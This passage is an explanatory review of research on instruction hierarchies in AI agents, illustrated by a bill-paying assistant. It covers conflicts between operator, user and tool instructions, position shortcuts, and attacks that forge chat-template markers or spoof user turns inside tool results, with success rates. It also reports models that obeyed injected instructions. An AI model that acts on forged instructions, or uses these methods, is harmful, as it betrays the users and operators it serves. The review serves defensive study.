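The first two rows give a rough comparison of order and source, with 50% meaning no effect for either. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, the later line won 89% of the time and the user's line beat the tool's 53% of the time, so order shifted the result 39 points from 50% and source shifted it 3. For gpt-oss-20b, order shifted it 8 points and source 27. But some of the user's advantage is unrelated to resolving conflicts, because even without a conflicting instruction, models carried out a user's line more often than the same line in a tool result, by up to 25 points.

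On Qwen 3, the operator's line did worse than an early line from any other source, so being in the system message gave it no visible protection. With Qwen3-8B without reasoning, an early line from the user, tool or saved note won about 16% of the time against a later one, while the operator's won 7%. Reasoning raised the operator's win rate at four of the five Qwen 3 sizes, by up to 13 points, but lowered it at five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes.

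OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. It was the only family that usually followed the operator's line when instructions conflicted. This is consistent with the training, but gpt-oss also has a different chat format, and the family has only two models.

Leaving out undecided replies also makes gpt-oss look better, because it took no action in about a fifth of its usable replies, mostly because it asked for missing content. If every usable reply without a winner counts as a loss for the operator, the operator's share falls to 51% for gpt-oss-120b and 35% for gpt-oss-20b. On the same count, the share for Qwen3.5-122B, which is about as large as gpt-oss-120b, is 30% without reasoning and 31% with it. This stricter count shows how often a model carries out the operator's policy. It is less useful for judging whom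 a model obeys, because a model that asks a question has not obeyed anyone else either.

Most of the instructions were also unusually short, at a single line. For 50 of the tool and file scenarios, Laddha and colleagues put each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words or a page of dated notes. The operator's share fell from 85% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b, from 76% to 46% for gpt-oss-20b and from 47% to 15% for Qwen3.5-122B without reasoning. In several Qwen configurations where the operator's share had been low, it rose instead. Tests with single-line instructions may therefore overstate how well a policy holds in a real deployment, at least for the models that followed it most often. The study ran only open-weight models, so it is unknown whether the large hosted models behave like any of these families.

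### A real system message against a label

A model could follow an operator's line over a conflicting one because the line is in a privileged role or because the text above it reads "Operator policy". Laddha and colleagues sent the same labelled line in either the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or an ordinary user message, and placed it either before or after the conflicting line. Two models show the range of results. Both figures for Qwen3-14B are with reasoning on.

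| Model and message | Operator's line first | Operator's line last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, developer message | 75% | 88% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b, labelled user message | 68% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B, system message | 22% | 64% | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B, labelled user message | 27% | 63% | 45% |

Averaging over the two positions largely removes the effect of order. The genuine role then gives the operator an advantage of about 20 points on gpt-oss-120b and none on Qwen3-14B, which followed order both when the role was real and when it was only claimed. This is some of the study's clearest evidence that a model can respond to a role tag beyond the content of the text, and that another model of a common kind may not.

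In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, when an operator's instruction came first, models followed it over a conflicting one less often if it was in the real system message than if it was labelled text in a user message. The difference was 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations, and even gpt-oss showed drops of 11 and 14 points. The privileged role appears to have weakened the instruction in these tasks, an effect the averages hide.

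But the comparison changes the position of the operator's line as well as its role. An agent needs a description of each tool it may call, and all three chat formats put these descriptions in the system or developer turn. An operator's line in the real system message therefore sits beside the tool descriptions, while the labelled version comes after them. The line might be less effective there because of the tool descriptions around it, or because it comes earlier than the labelled version. Formatting tasks, which need no tools of their own, showed no clear loss in any configuration, which fits this explanation.

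Tool descriptions can't explain everything, though. Tasks about the order of steps or about refusing an action also offer tools. On those tasks, the real role helped gpt-oss by 19 and 26 points, while most Qwen configurations again did worse with it. Settling the matter would require moving the tool descriptions while leaving the operator's line in place. Until then, the result is a good reason to test where a policy works best, but weak evidence that models rank the system role below the user role.

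Sending the operator's policy last raised its share by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3, but the policy won a majority in only three of ten configurations. An injected instruction that arrives late gets the same benefit. Operators also can't always send their policy last, since Qwen 3.5's chat template rejects a system message that doesn't come first.

### More than two instructions

Agents often have more than two sources to reconcile, and it is tempting to rank the sources by their results in pairs. Laddha and colleagues show why that can fail. Suppose a model applies one of three orders of preference among instructions A, B and C, with these probabilities:

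| | Orders of preference and their probabilities | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Most frequent winner of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A, B, C: 50%; B, A, C: 20%; C, B, A: 30% | 50% | 70% | 70% | A |
| Model 2 | A, B, C: 20%; B, A, C: 50%; C, A, B: 30% | 50% | 70% | 70% | B |

Tests of pairs could never tell these models apart, yet they favour different instructions when all three are present.

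The researchers therefore measured how well results from pairs forecast conflicts among three and five sources. Leaving aside replies that no source won, one of their forecasts gives instruction i the probability

P(i) = exp(a·rᵢ + sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a·rⱼ + sⱼ)

where rᵢ is the instruction's place among its rivals, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, a is the weight of order, and sᵢ is the strength of the source. Setting every s to zero gives a forecast from order alone.

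A forecast scores 0% if it is as accurate as a uniform guess and 100% if it is as accurate as knowing in advance how often each source wins in each arrangement. Forecasts based on order alone scored 50 to 62% on Qwen 3, but only 1% and 27% on the two gpt-oss models. Adding the strength of each source improved the forecast for both gpt-oss models and for ten of fourteen Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only three of ten Qwen 3 configurations. So for most Qwen 3 configurations, knowing which source gave which instruction hardly improved the forecast.

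Knowing the task's position helped in all 26. On Qwen3-14B without reasoning, the later line won 96% of the time when it came after the task and 75% when both lines came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. That reading is reasonable when a user has changed their mind, but a tool result also comes after the task that made the agent call the tool, so an invoice returned by a tool could be treated as a correction just because it comes after the task.

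### Stated priorities and unmentioned conflicts

An operator could try to settle conflicts with an explicit order of priority. In another of the experiments, a system message said that lower numbers take precedence, and two conflicting instructions each had a number from 1 to 6. Qwen3-8B without reasoning was once given snake_case with priority 2, followed by camelCase with priority 5, and wrongly used camelCase. Across the 26 configurations, the models followed the rule in 51 to 99% of decided replies. Reasoning helped most of the Qwen models, raising Qwen3.5-122B, for instance, from 76% to 95%.

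Those figures overstate practical reliability. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed the rule in 98.5% of decided replies but in 87% of usable ones, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 92% of decided replies but in 48% of usable ones. For every configuration, the data rule out a 95% success rate over usable replies, even with only two priority levels. The priority numbers were also plain text inside user messages, so the experiment measures whether a model applies a stated rule. That ability is useful to an operator only if nobody else can write the numbers.

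The models rarely mentioned the conflict. By the researchers' keyword patterns, at most 2.9% of decided replies to paired conflicts flagged or hedged it. In one exception, Qwen3.5-27B listed five contradictory instructions and chose the user's as the most immediate and explicit. An agent that silently dropped the firm's €500 rule would give Maya no reason to check the payment. Qwen's replies followed the earlier line more often when they named the conflict, by 20 points on Qwen 3 and 16 on Qwen 3.5, but there were few such replies, and naming the conflict may not have caused the difference.

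### Why newer instructions might win

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, had already found that models from 2024 and earlier strongly favoured the current message. In one of their tasks, a system message set formatting rules for a two-turn conversation. They added conflicting instructions first to the earlier turn, then to the user's current message as well. In a separate condition, the rules came from the current message and only the earlier turn conflicted with them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the average covers six models.

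| Condition | Average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everything agrees with the system message | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Part of the earlier turn conflicts with it | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| More of the earlier turn conflicts with it | 59.5 | 73.2 |
| The current user message conflicts with it too | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| The earlier turn conflicts with the current message, which should win | 84.2 | 86.6 |

The last two rows are the most informative. A model that always obeyed the current message would fail in the first and succeed in the second, and the results are close to that. With no conflict and all the instructions in a single user message, the average was 85.9, so an outdated request in the earlier turn barely lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in which models typically learn to follow the most recent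 instruction when users change their requests. If the training examples seldom include a later message that the model should ignore in favor of an earlier one, "obey the newest message" and "obey the newest message from someone entitled to change the instructions" would earn the same reward.

The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not retrain a model to test it. In their task, the newest user message was also the one the model had to answer, so its relevance might explain part of its influence. Relevance can't be the only reason, because in Laddha's comparison of one message with two, both lines came before the task and Qwen 3 still usually followed the later one.

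Wording also mattered in *IHEval*. In its text-generation tasks, models averaged 50.6 when only the higher-ranked instruction was strictly worded and 10.4 when only the lower-ranked one was. Telling the models in the system message to follow the hierarchy did not noticeably help. The newer Qwen models' success with numbered priorities suggests that explicit rules may work better now, at least when each instruction has its priority number right beside it.

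### Late in the input, or late in time

A passage can come last in the input and still be old. For example, Maya's agent may open an invoice that the printing company wrote a month before she asked for the payment. Passages appear in the order the harness added them, which is a poor guide to when they were written.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) varied the date of the evidence separately from its position in the prompt, using factual evidence instead of instructions. In one example, a patient's risk readings from 14:02 to 14:09 are high, a written summary covering 14:26 to 14:33 describes a low risk, and the model must predict the risk at 14:34. The researchers built the data so that the newer source was always right, and placed it either first or last in the prompt. They ran seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 cases for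 each type of conflict.

Most models followed the source with the newer date fairly reliably, and they responded to dates more consistently than to signs that a source was incomplete or corrupted. Position also affected accuracy, which was generally higher when the newer source came last, though Gemma-2-9B did well in either order. Even when both sources covered the same period, the models tended to follow the one that came later in the prompt.

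The result may not apply to instructions. A newer reading is better evidence about a changing risk, but a newer command is not binding if its author lacks authority. The prompts also included a note that one source might be more recent than the other, which may have drawn attention to the dates.

The saved notes in Laddha's experiments indirectly test whether models favor the newer instruction. Their label places them in an earlier session, so they are older than the user's line wherever they appear. A model that went by age should prefer the user's line in both orders, but with the orders combined, models followed the note and the user's line about equally often in most configurations. However, the label gave no date, and a saved preference can reasonably outlast the session it came from. If Maya's note says she prefers bank transfers and today she asks to pay by card, a harness that adds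 the note after her request could still give the old preference an advantage. Stating the dates might help, but a date typed into an invoice is as easy to forge as any other text.

### When the later message should win

Under OpenAI's October 2025 ranking, Maya's agent should resolve conflicts between an earlier and a later instruction as follows:

| Earlier instruction | Later instruction | Which should win |
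|---|---|---|
| Maya: pay today | Maya: pay on Friday | Later |
| The firm: ask before paying any bill above €500 | The firm: ask only above €1,000 | Later |
| The invoice: pay by card | Maya: pay by bank transfer | Later |
| Maya: pay by bank transfer | The invoice: pay by card | Earlier |
| The firm: ask before paying any bill above €500 | Maya: pay this €620 bill without asking | Earlier |

Order and rank conflict only in the last two rows. Even there, a single failure could have another cause, such as a general preference for paying by card. The third and fourth rows together make a better test because they contain the same two instructions in opposite orders. An agent that goes by source would use a bank transfer both times, while one that goes by order would switch payment methods. The first row is also needed because an agent that never revised its choice would pass the last two.

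Later lines win 69 to 89% of the time on Qwen 3, but by this standard only some of those wins are errors. They include cases in which a user rightly overrides a tool result, cases in which a tool result wrongly overrides a user, and conflicts between a user's line and a saved note with the same role. The operator's win rate of 6 to 17% is much stronger evidence that source had too little weight, because every line competing with the operator's came later and ranked lower.

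The choice of hierarchy also affects what counts as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues rank the current user message above the conversation history, as do Kariyappa and Suh, so a model that follows the current message over an earlier one is partly following rank. When Kariyappa and Suh have a model review a reply, they ask separately whether the latest request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction and whether the reply violated that instruction. A reply can obey the instruction even when the request conflicts with it, for instance by carrying out only the permitted part of the request.

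To resolve a conflict correctly, a model also has to know which earlier instructions still apply. *When Instructions Change* (2026) describes training a model to begin its reasoning at every turn by listing which instructions are in force and which have lapsed. The model has to rebuild this list from the conversation each time. Where two instructions conflict, the training examples list only the one that takes precedence as active. Because the list comes right before the model plans its answer, an active rule from the start of the session appears again late in the context.

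Such a list works only if the rules for changing it depend on who asks for the change. If a line in the invoice could mark the firm's €500 limit as lapsed, the agent would pay the €620 bill while still following its list.

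## Closeness to the start of the input as a substitute for the system role

The system message comes first in almost every conversation used to train a chat model. A model can therefore treat whatever text is nearest the start of the input as the system prompt, rather than relying on the role tag, and lose almost no accuracy in training.

The two methods give different answers when the operator's rule is not at the start of the input. Suppose the firm's system message opens with several sentences about politeness and only then gives the €500 rule. A model that reads the tag treats the whole message as the operator's, while a model that goes by closeness to the start gives the sentences about politeness full authority and may rank the €500 rule no higher than the invoice. This can happen without forgery if the firm puts its general remarks first.

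### A shortcut through the type of task

Wang and colleagues came across the closeness shortcut after removing another one. Their harmless training data covered 50 different tasks, such as summarizing or translating a text, each assigned in the system message. They tested the trained Llama model in an unfamiliar setting, where the system message told it to grant access only to a user who gave the right password. The attacks, taken from the online games Gandalf and Tensor Trust, were attempts to extract the system message or gain access without the password.

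Training helped much less against the Tensor Trust attacks than against the Gandalf ones, raising the score on each of two sets only from 4% to 33%. In one failure, a user message asked for a grammar check, and the model checked the grammar instead of looking for the password. System messages had assigned similar tasks in training, so the model apparently took the type of task as a sign that the message came from the operator. That would also explain why swapping the contents of the system and user messages had hardly changed its outputs.

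Wang and colleagues added examples with the system and user contents swapped, in which the right answer still ignored the user's request. Scores rose to 96% on Tensor Trust's extraction attacks and 72% on its hijacking attacks, which try to gain access. In the new data, the type of task no longer predicted the role, but order still did, and the operator's key instruction was still at the very start of the system message.

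### Isolating distance from the start

Real system messages usually contain more than one key instruction, so Wang and colleagues added general sentences, beginning with "You are an AI assistant". These sentences made the model much more likely to follow the user's attack when they came before the key instruction, but did fairly little harm when they came after it.

The researchers used a simpler test to measure this effect closely. The system message asked a yes-or-no question, whether the user's text contained a certain password, while the user's text was written to make the reply begin with some other word. The model scored 100% with no general sentences added. Adding the first ones cut the score to below 50%, and adding more lowered it slowly.

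General sentences add meaning as well as distance, so Wang and colleagues also made two changes that affect little besides distance. In one, they put blank tokens such as line breaks before the key instruction. In the other, they left the text alone and raised the position numbers that the model receives to mark the key instruction's place in the sequence. Both changes gradually weakened the key instruction as the distance grew. Blank tokens are unusual text, and raised numbers leave an unusual gap in the numbering, but neither change has the other's flaw, so together they are good evidence that distance matters.

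They explain the slow decline better than the sudden drop. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model treated the general sentences as its privileged instruction and gave the key instruction and the attack the same lower status. If so, the added text probably has to read like an instruction to have its full effect, and blank tokens don't read like one.

Wang and colleagues guess that pretraining leads models to go by distance from the start of the input even when role markers are present. Every text has a beginning, but few texts outside chat data contain role markers, so a model may start its chat training much better at recognising the first tokens than at using the markers.

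This evidence comes from fine-tuning small models on a narrow set of examples, and larger commercial models may have learned from more varied system messages. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) used filler text to move a block of definitions to the start or end of the system prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 84% with the definitions at the start and 89% with them at the end, while GPT-5.4 scored 94% and 90%, so being near the start gave no consistent advantage. However, no user message competed with the definitions, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the damage under attack, when the user's text contained a competing instruction.

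### A gap in the position numbers

More varied data can reduce the closeness shortcut too. It became weaker when Wang and colleagues trained on examples with general sentences ahead of the key instruction. They expected further shortcuts to appear, though, and wanted every token to carry a stronger sign of its role. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, adds a fixed number d to the position number of every token after the system message. If the last system token is at position k, the token at position t gets the new number

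p(t) = t, if t ≤ k

p(t) = t + d, if t > k

Suppose the firm's system message occupies positions 0 to 59 and Maya's message starts at 60. With d = 512, her first token gets the number 572 and her second 573. Distances within each message stay the same, so the model should still read both normally. But the distance between the last system token and Maya's first token grows from 1 to 513. The harness assigns the numbers, so nobody can change them by typing into a message. The model learns what the gap means through fine-tuning.

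The table gives the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted. The gap column uses the original training data with d = 512, and the last column uses the swapped examples without a gap.

| Attacks | Before training | Standard training | With the gap | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
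| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The gap clearly helped against extraction. The fall from 90% to 85% is about six of 114 attacks, and the rise from 33% to 37% is about 20 of 500, so either change could be due to chance. On Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, the gap raised the extraction score from 70% to 92% and the hijacking score from 37% to 50%. The Gandalf scores were already at 99% or more. Fine-tuning the embeddings of the role markers, another way to strengthen the signal, changed Llama's scores by no more than 3 points.

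Better data did more than the gap to reduce Llama's reliance on the task-type shortcut. The evidence for the gap is stronger with the closeness shortcut. After training on the data with swapped examples, Llama and Gemma models with the gap resisted attacks better than the alternatives when general sentences came before the key instruction. The gap lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks only slightly, from 98% to 96 or 97%.

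The gap could also teach a model a new version of the old shortcut. If the training prompts are short and d is 512, every user token has a position number above 512 and every system token has a much lower one. A model could learn to treat tokens with high numbers as data instead of using the gap, and it would then treat the end of a thousand-token system prompt as user text. Tests with system prompts longer than d would show whether this happens. The experiments also covered only two roles, while Maya's agent has to distinguish five.

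### System status inside gpt-oss-20b

Ye and colleagues looked in a model's activations for signs that it uses closeness to the start of the input as a substitute for the system role. They used the role probes they had trained on neutral text with positions evened out. They removed the tags from 200 real conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. If the model identified roles by their tags, the probe's system score should have jumped there.

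Untagged text at the start scored nearly 100%, and the score fell almost steadily after that. The genuine system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Ye and colleagues conclude that both the tag and the position affect the model's representation of the system role, and that position has the stronger effect. In their view, swapping text between the system and user roles often leaves behaviour unchanged because the model does not detect the swap.

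The probe's scores also predicted ordinary failures of the instruction hierarchy to some extent. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of system score to user score predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone and 0.52 for shuffled labels. These results link the score to behaviour, but they don't show that position caused the failures.

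The experiment covers one model and one system prompt, and gpt-oss is an unusual choice. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the documentation of a fine-tuning toolkit, the system role in gpt-oss holds the reasoning effort, built-in tools and facts such as the knowledge cutoff. An operator's policy normally goes in the separate developer role. The example input in OpenAI's guide to the format opens with a system message that begins "You are ChatGPT". So in nearly all of this model's training, the system message probably came first and contained one particular text, and a system message at token 100 would be very unlike what it was trained on. Testing the developer role would give better evidence of how the model treats operators' instructions.

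The near-100% score for untagged text is also hard to interpret. The probe was trained only on tagged passages, and it must divide its probability among the roles it was trained on. Untagged text at the start of an input shares its position with a system message, so the score may reflect little more than that position. The probe also learned to recognise the system role in training passages that had filler before the system tag, so the tag's effect can remain detectable away from the start. The shuffled, untagged conversation may therefore have contributed to the low score of 5%.

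Behavioural tests support this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b followed a demand 20 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when it was the first of two demands in a single user message. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20b followed an operator's line that came after a conflicting one in 88% of decided replies when the line was in a real developer message, and in 63% when it was labelled user text. The model can evidently use a role tag far from the start, so the claim that it never detects a swap is too strong.

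### Early text and later messages

The idea that models treat text near the start of the input as the system prompt seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen models favour later messages. If they did treat early text this way, the operator's line should have won on Qwen 3 because it came first, but it nearly always lost.

The two tendencies can coexist if they affect different steps. Closeness to the start may influence which text the model takes for the system prompt, while order influences which instruction the model follows among those it ranks equally. The experiments by Wang and colleagues may show both. After the general sentences had taken the privileged place, the model followed the later attack over the key instruction. Qwen 3 might recognise early text as a system prompt but give system prompts little authority. Checking this would require using role probes on Qwen as well as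 examining its replies.

A system prompt might also lose influence because the model pays less attention to it as the conversation grows. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of total attention that open-weight models gave to the system message over five turns. The share declined, and relabelling the same text as a user message barely changed it. But any message makes up a smaller part of a longer conversation, and an average over every layer can hide a few components that do respond to the role tag.

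Their behavioural results show less decay than they seem to. In conversations whose turns depended on each other, GPT-4o met every relevant system constraint in 85% of first turns, but did so in all five turns in only 34% of conversations. A model with a constant 80% success rate per turn would succeed in all five turns 33% of the time.

### The same information in the system or user prompt

Moving information between the system prompt and the user's message usually changes both its role and its position. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness, and put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models then described each of the 50 groups in about 200 words.

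A classifier scored how negative each description was. For a described group j, the bias is the spread of its scores across the audiences i:

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the negativity of the description of group j written for audience i. A model that described centrists in the same tone to everyone would have a bias of 0 for that group. Neumann and colleagues averaged the bias over all groups and subtracted the user-prompt average from the system-prompt average.

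| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

In five of the six models, the system prompt produced more bias than the user's message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve a system of exploitation when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but it gave a neutral account of centrists' views when the same identity appeared in the user's message. In a second experiment, the models ranked cases for scarce resources such as organ transplants. Again in five of six models, an explicit identity changed the rankings more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

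The title attributes the effect to position, but the wording also differed between the two conditions. The user's message only stated an identity, as in "I am a Christian", while the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could produce slanted descriptions in any role. It could also explain why the larger models showed larger differences, if they follow such instructions more closely. The study is good evidence that operators can bias answers in ways users don't see, but it cannot show whether the system role or an early position has any effect of its own.

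Studies that move identical text between the system prompt and the user's message have less consistent results. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put the same block of rules in the system prompt or at the top of the user's message, leaving the system prompt empty in the second case, so the rules came before the task both times. With 160 rules, the user's message worked better for Claude Haiku, by 6.6 points, and for one Qwen model, by 5.1. The system prompt worked better for Gemini Flash, by 8.7 points, and slightly better for another Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. In *SCOPE* (2025), an agent solved 46% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, with its guidelines in the system prompt and 41% with them in the user prompt. The differences can be much larger in models that produce speech. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini followed an instruction to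 speak sadly about 50% less when it was in the system message. None of these tests put the operator's instructions in conflict with the user's, so they measure how well a model follows instructions in each place and provide little evidence about authority.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separates the effects of role and position by moving a note with fixed wording. The note named a wrong option and was added to multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had consistently answered correctly. It was placed at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options. Moving it between the first two places changes its role but barely changes its position, while moving it between the last two keeps it in the user's message but shifts it from before the question to after it.

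| Change in the note's place | Change in errors, bare note | Change in errors, note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| From the top of the user's message to the end of the system message | −3.4 points | −5.6 points |
| From after the options to the top of the user's message | −7.8 points | +27.3 points |

Position had the larger effect, but its direction depended on the content. A bare claim did more harm just before the model answered, while a claim with an argument did more harm before the question. An earlier position therefore doesn't make every text more persuasive. The system role made this note slightly less persuasive. The experiment measures which claims the model accepted, not whose instructions it followed. It also uses a model from the Qwen 3.5 family, in which the operator's early line was usually overridden. The role could matter more in gpt-oss.

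## Imitated message formatting

An outsider who writes a tool result controls every character in it, but not where it appears in the input. The printing company could include in its invoice the characters that close a tool message, followed by those that open a message from Maya. Whether this works depends first on the tokenizer and then on the model.

### The same characters as different tokens

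A typical tokenizer first searches the text for entries in a table of added tokens and replaces each match with that token's reserved number. It then splits the remaining text into ordinary words and pieces of words. The first step is necessary to encode the chat template's own markers, but the same function usually processes the messages too, so a marker typed into an invoice also gets the reserved number.

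Hugging Face, whose software many open-weight models use, documents an option that splits typed markers into ordinary pieces, but it is off by default. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) reports a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that this default can create vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks", in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

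Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers. By default, all of them converted a marker typed into a user message into the genuine token. With the splitting option on, 56.6% still did so for at least one marker, because the option covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. It most often missed the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on.

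When the tokenizer makes this mistake, even a model that reads roles perfectly will attribute the forged passage to Maya. Yang and colleagues propose giving the reserved tokens no written form, so only the template code can insert them.

When the tokenizer does split a typed marker, the model receives several ordinary tokens (six for Qwen 3's opening marker). A correct role lookup would skip them. But together they still spell out what looks like the start of a message, and pretraining data probably includes many transcripts whose speaker headings are ordinary text. The model may therefore treat the imitation as a message boundary too.

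### How much the genuine token adds

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ChatBug* that users don't have to follow the chat template a model is expected to follow, and used this to bypass the safety training of eight models. For example, leaving out the template's markers raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully from 0% to 50%. Training Vicuna, an older open model, on such attacks stopped nearly all of them from working, but lowered its score on a general conversation test from 6.28 to 6.02.

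*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested imitated formatting on agents by wrapping hostile instructions inside tool results in the target model's own chat format. This raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. Other models' formats sometimes worked too. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of hostile tool results, Google's Gemma 3 format raised the success rate against xAI's Grok-3 from 2.3% to 50.9%. Gemma's markers are presumably not special tokens in Grok-3, so their appearance must have had some effect. When an open model is attacked in its own format, though, the experiment can't separate the effect of a marker's appearance from that of its reserved token ID.

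Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated them by keeping the text identical and changing only the tokenization. They ran 400 InjecAgent cases in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a harmful tool. Splitting the markers also makes the input longer, so they split enough ordinary words in the version with genuine tokens to match the length. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

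| Model | Genuine markers | Same markers as ordinary text | Role names in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

On the first three models, the genuine token accounts for most of the attack's success, and on two of them the imitation succeeded less often than plain role names. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it acts, responded to the imitation almost as strongly as to the genuine token. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, the imitation's success fell to 35.8%, while the genuine markers kept their effect. Apparently the model had used its reasoning to infer from the text that a new message had begun, which made it more vulnerable to the imitation.

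Zhan and colleagues suggest that genuine markers gain their authority in post-training, where they appear only at real message boundaries. In all three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version favoured genuine markers more than its base version did.

A marker can keep that authority without its reserved number. Every token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. On Llama, the attack kept its full strength when the researchers replaced the marker's vector with that of the nearest ordinary token. An attacker can exploit this without producing a special token. With all genuine markers blocked, a search over alternative spellings found one that succeeded in 92.2% of cases on Llama, compared with 98.0% when nothing was blocked. Splitting typed markers therefore stops the simplest attack on such a model but gives much less protection against an adaptive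 one.

Yang and colleagues found that appearance mattered more in a different setting. They put a harmless extra instruction into the user's text and measured how often five models followed it. When the system message only stated the task, the models followed the instruction 62.4% of the time with no marker, 92.8% with imitated markers that opened a new user message, and 99.9% with genuine ones. Misspelled markers were as effective as exact imitations. The models had little reason to refuse, so anything that resembled a message boundary may have been enough to make them comply.

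The genuine token mattered more once the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data:

| How the instruction begins | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitated markers | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| Genuine markers | 98.3% | 99.0% |

These two models respond to both the appearance of a marker and its reserved number. Elsewhere, the extra sentence stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and none on gpt-oss-20b.

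### Impersonating the user without special tokens

Edelman and colleagues tested what an attacker can do when the tokenizer splits up every marker that the attacker types into a tool result. They call impersonating a user *role spoofing*. Their injections imitated the message formatting and continued the conversation as if the model had already answered and the user had then asked for something else.

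For each model, the experiment used more than a hundred random pairs of a genuine and a hostile task from AgentDojo's workspace tasks. In the control condition, the real user asked for the hostile task after the model finished the genuine one.

| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |
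| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out few of these tasks whether the request was real or imitated, and its ratio exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 acted on the imitation less often than on the real request, so something about the source affected them.

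These rates assume that nothing in the tool output is escaped, which makes the attack easier. Escaping means replacing characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes, so that text can't break out of the data format around it. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a format that escapes text, so Edelman and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with other AgentDojo results. They also retested two models with escaping. GPT-5.4 carried out injected requests 87% as often as real ones with YAML and 83% as often with JSON. Claude Opus 5 carried them out 84% as often with JSON, but the attack failed with YAML. Escaping can therefore help a lot in one format and only a little in another.

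In the paper's own set of 24 tasks, which included sending an invoice's total to an outside account, the injections succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six models. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%. Its resistance doesn't seem to be general, since in AgentDojo it followed injections almost as often as it followed the user's instructions.

### Tracking roles by content or by structure

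Edelman and colleagues divide faulty methods of tracking roles into two kinds. *Content-based* methods rely on a message's style and meaning, while careless *structure-based* methods accept anything that resembles a role marker. Injections that imitate both content and formatting can't show which kind a model uses.

The "Who Said What" test measures whether a model can tell who sent a snippet, including when the content or structure is misleading. To make the content misleading, the researchers combined the text of several consecutive messages from real agent conversations into a single message, with no markers in between, and asked about a snippet that had originally come from a different role. To make the structure misleading, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of the sender, and surrounded some of it with imitated markers.

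Misleading content hardly ever caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitated markers did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with misleading structure. Qwen3.5-27B failed completely on both.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the models. Edelman and colleagues chose the most effective style of imitated marker for each model but used one recipe for the misleading content, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. The test is also sensitive to wording, and the researchers don't claim that any model relies on a fixed mixture of the two methods.

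### A two-layer model of how the fault arises

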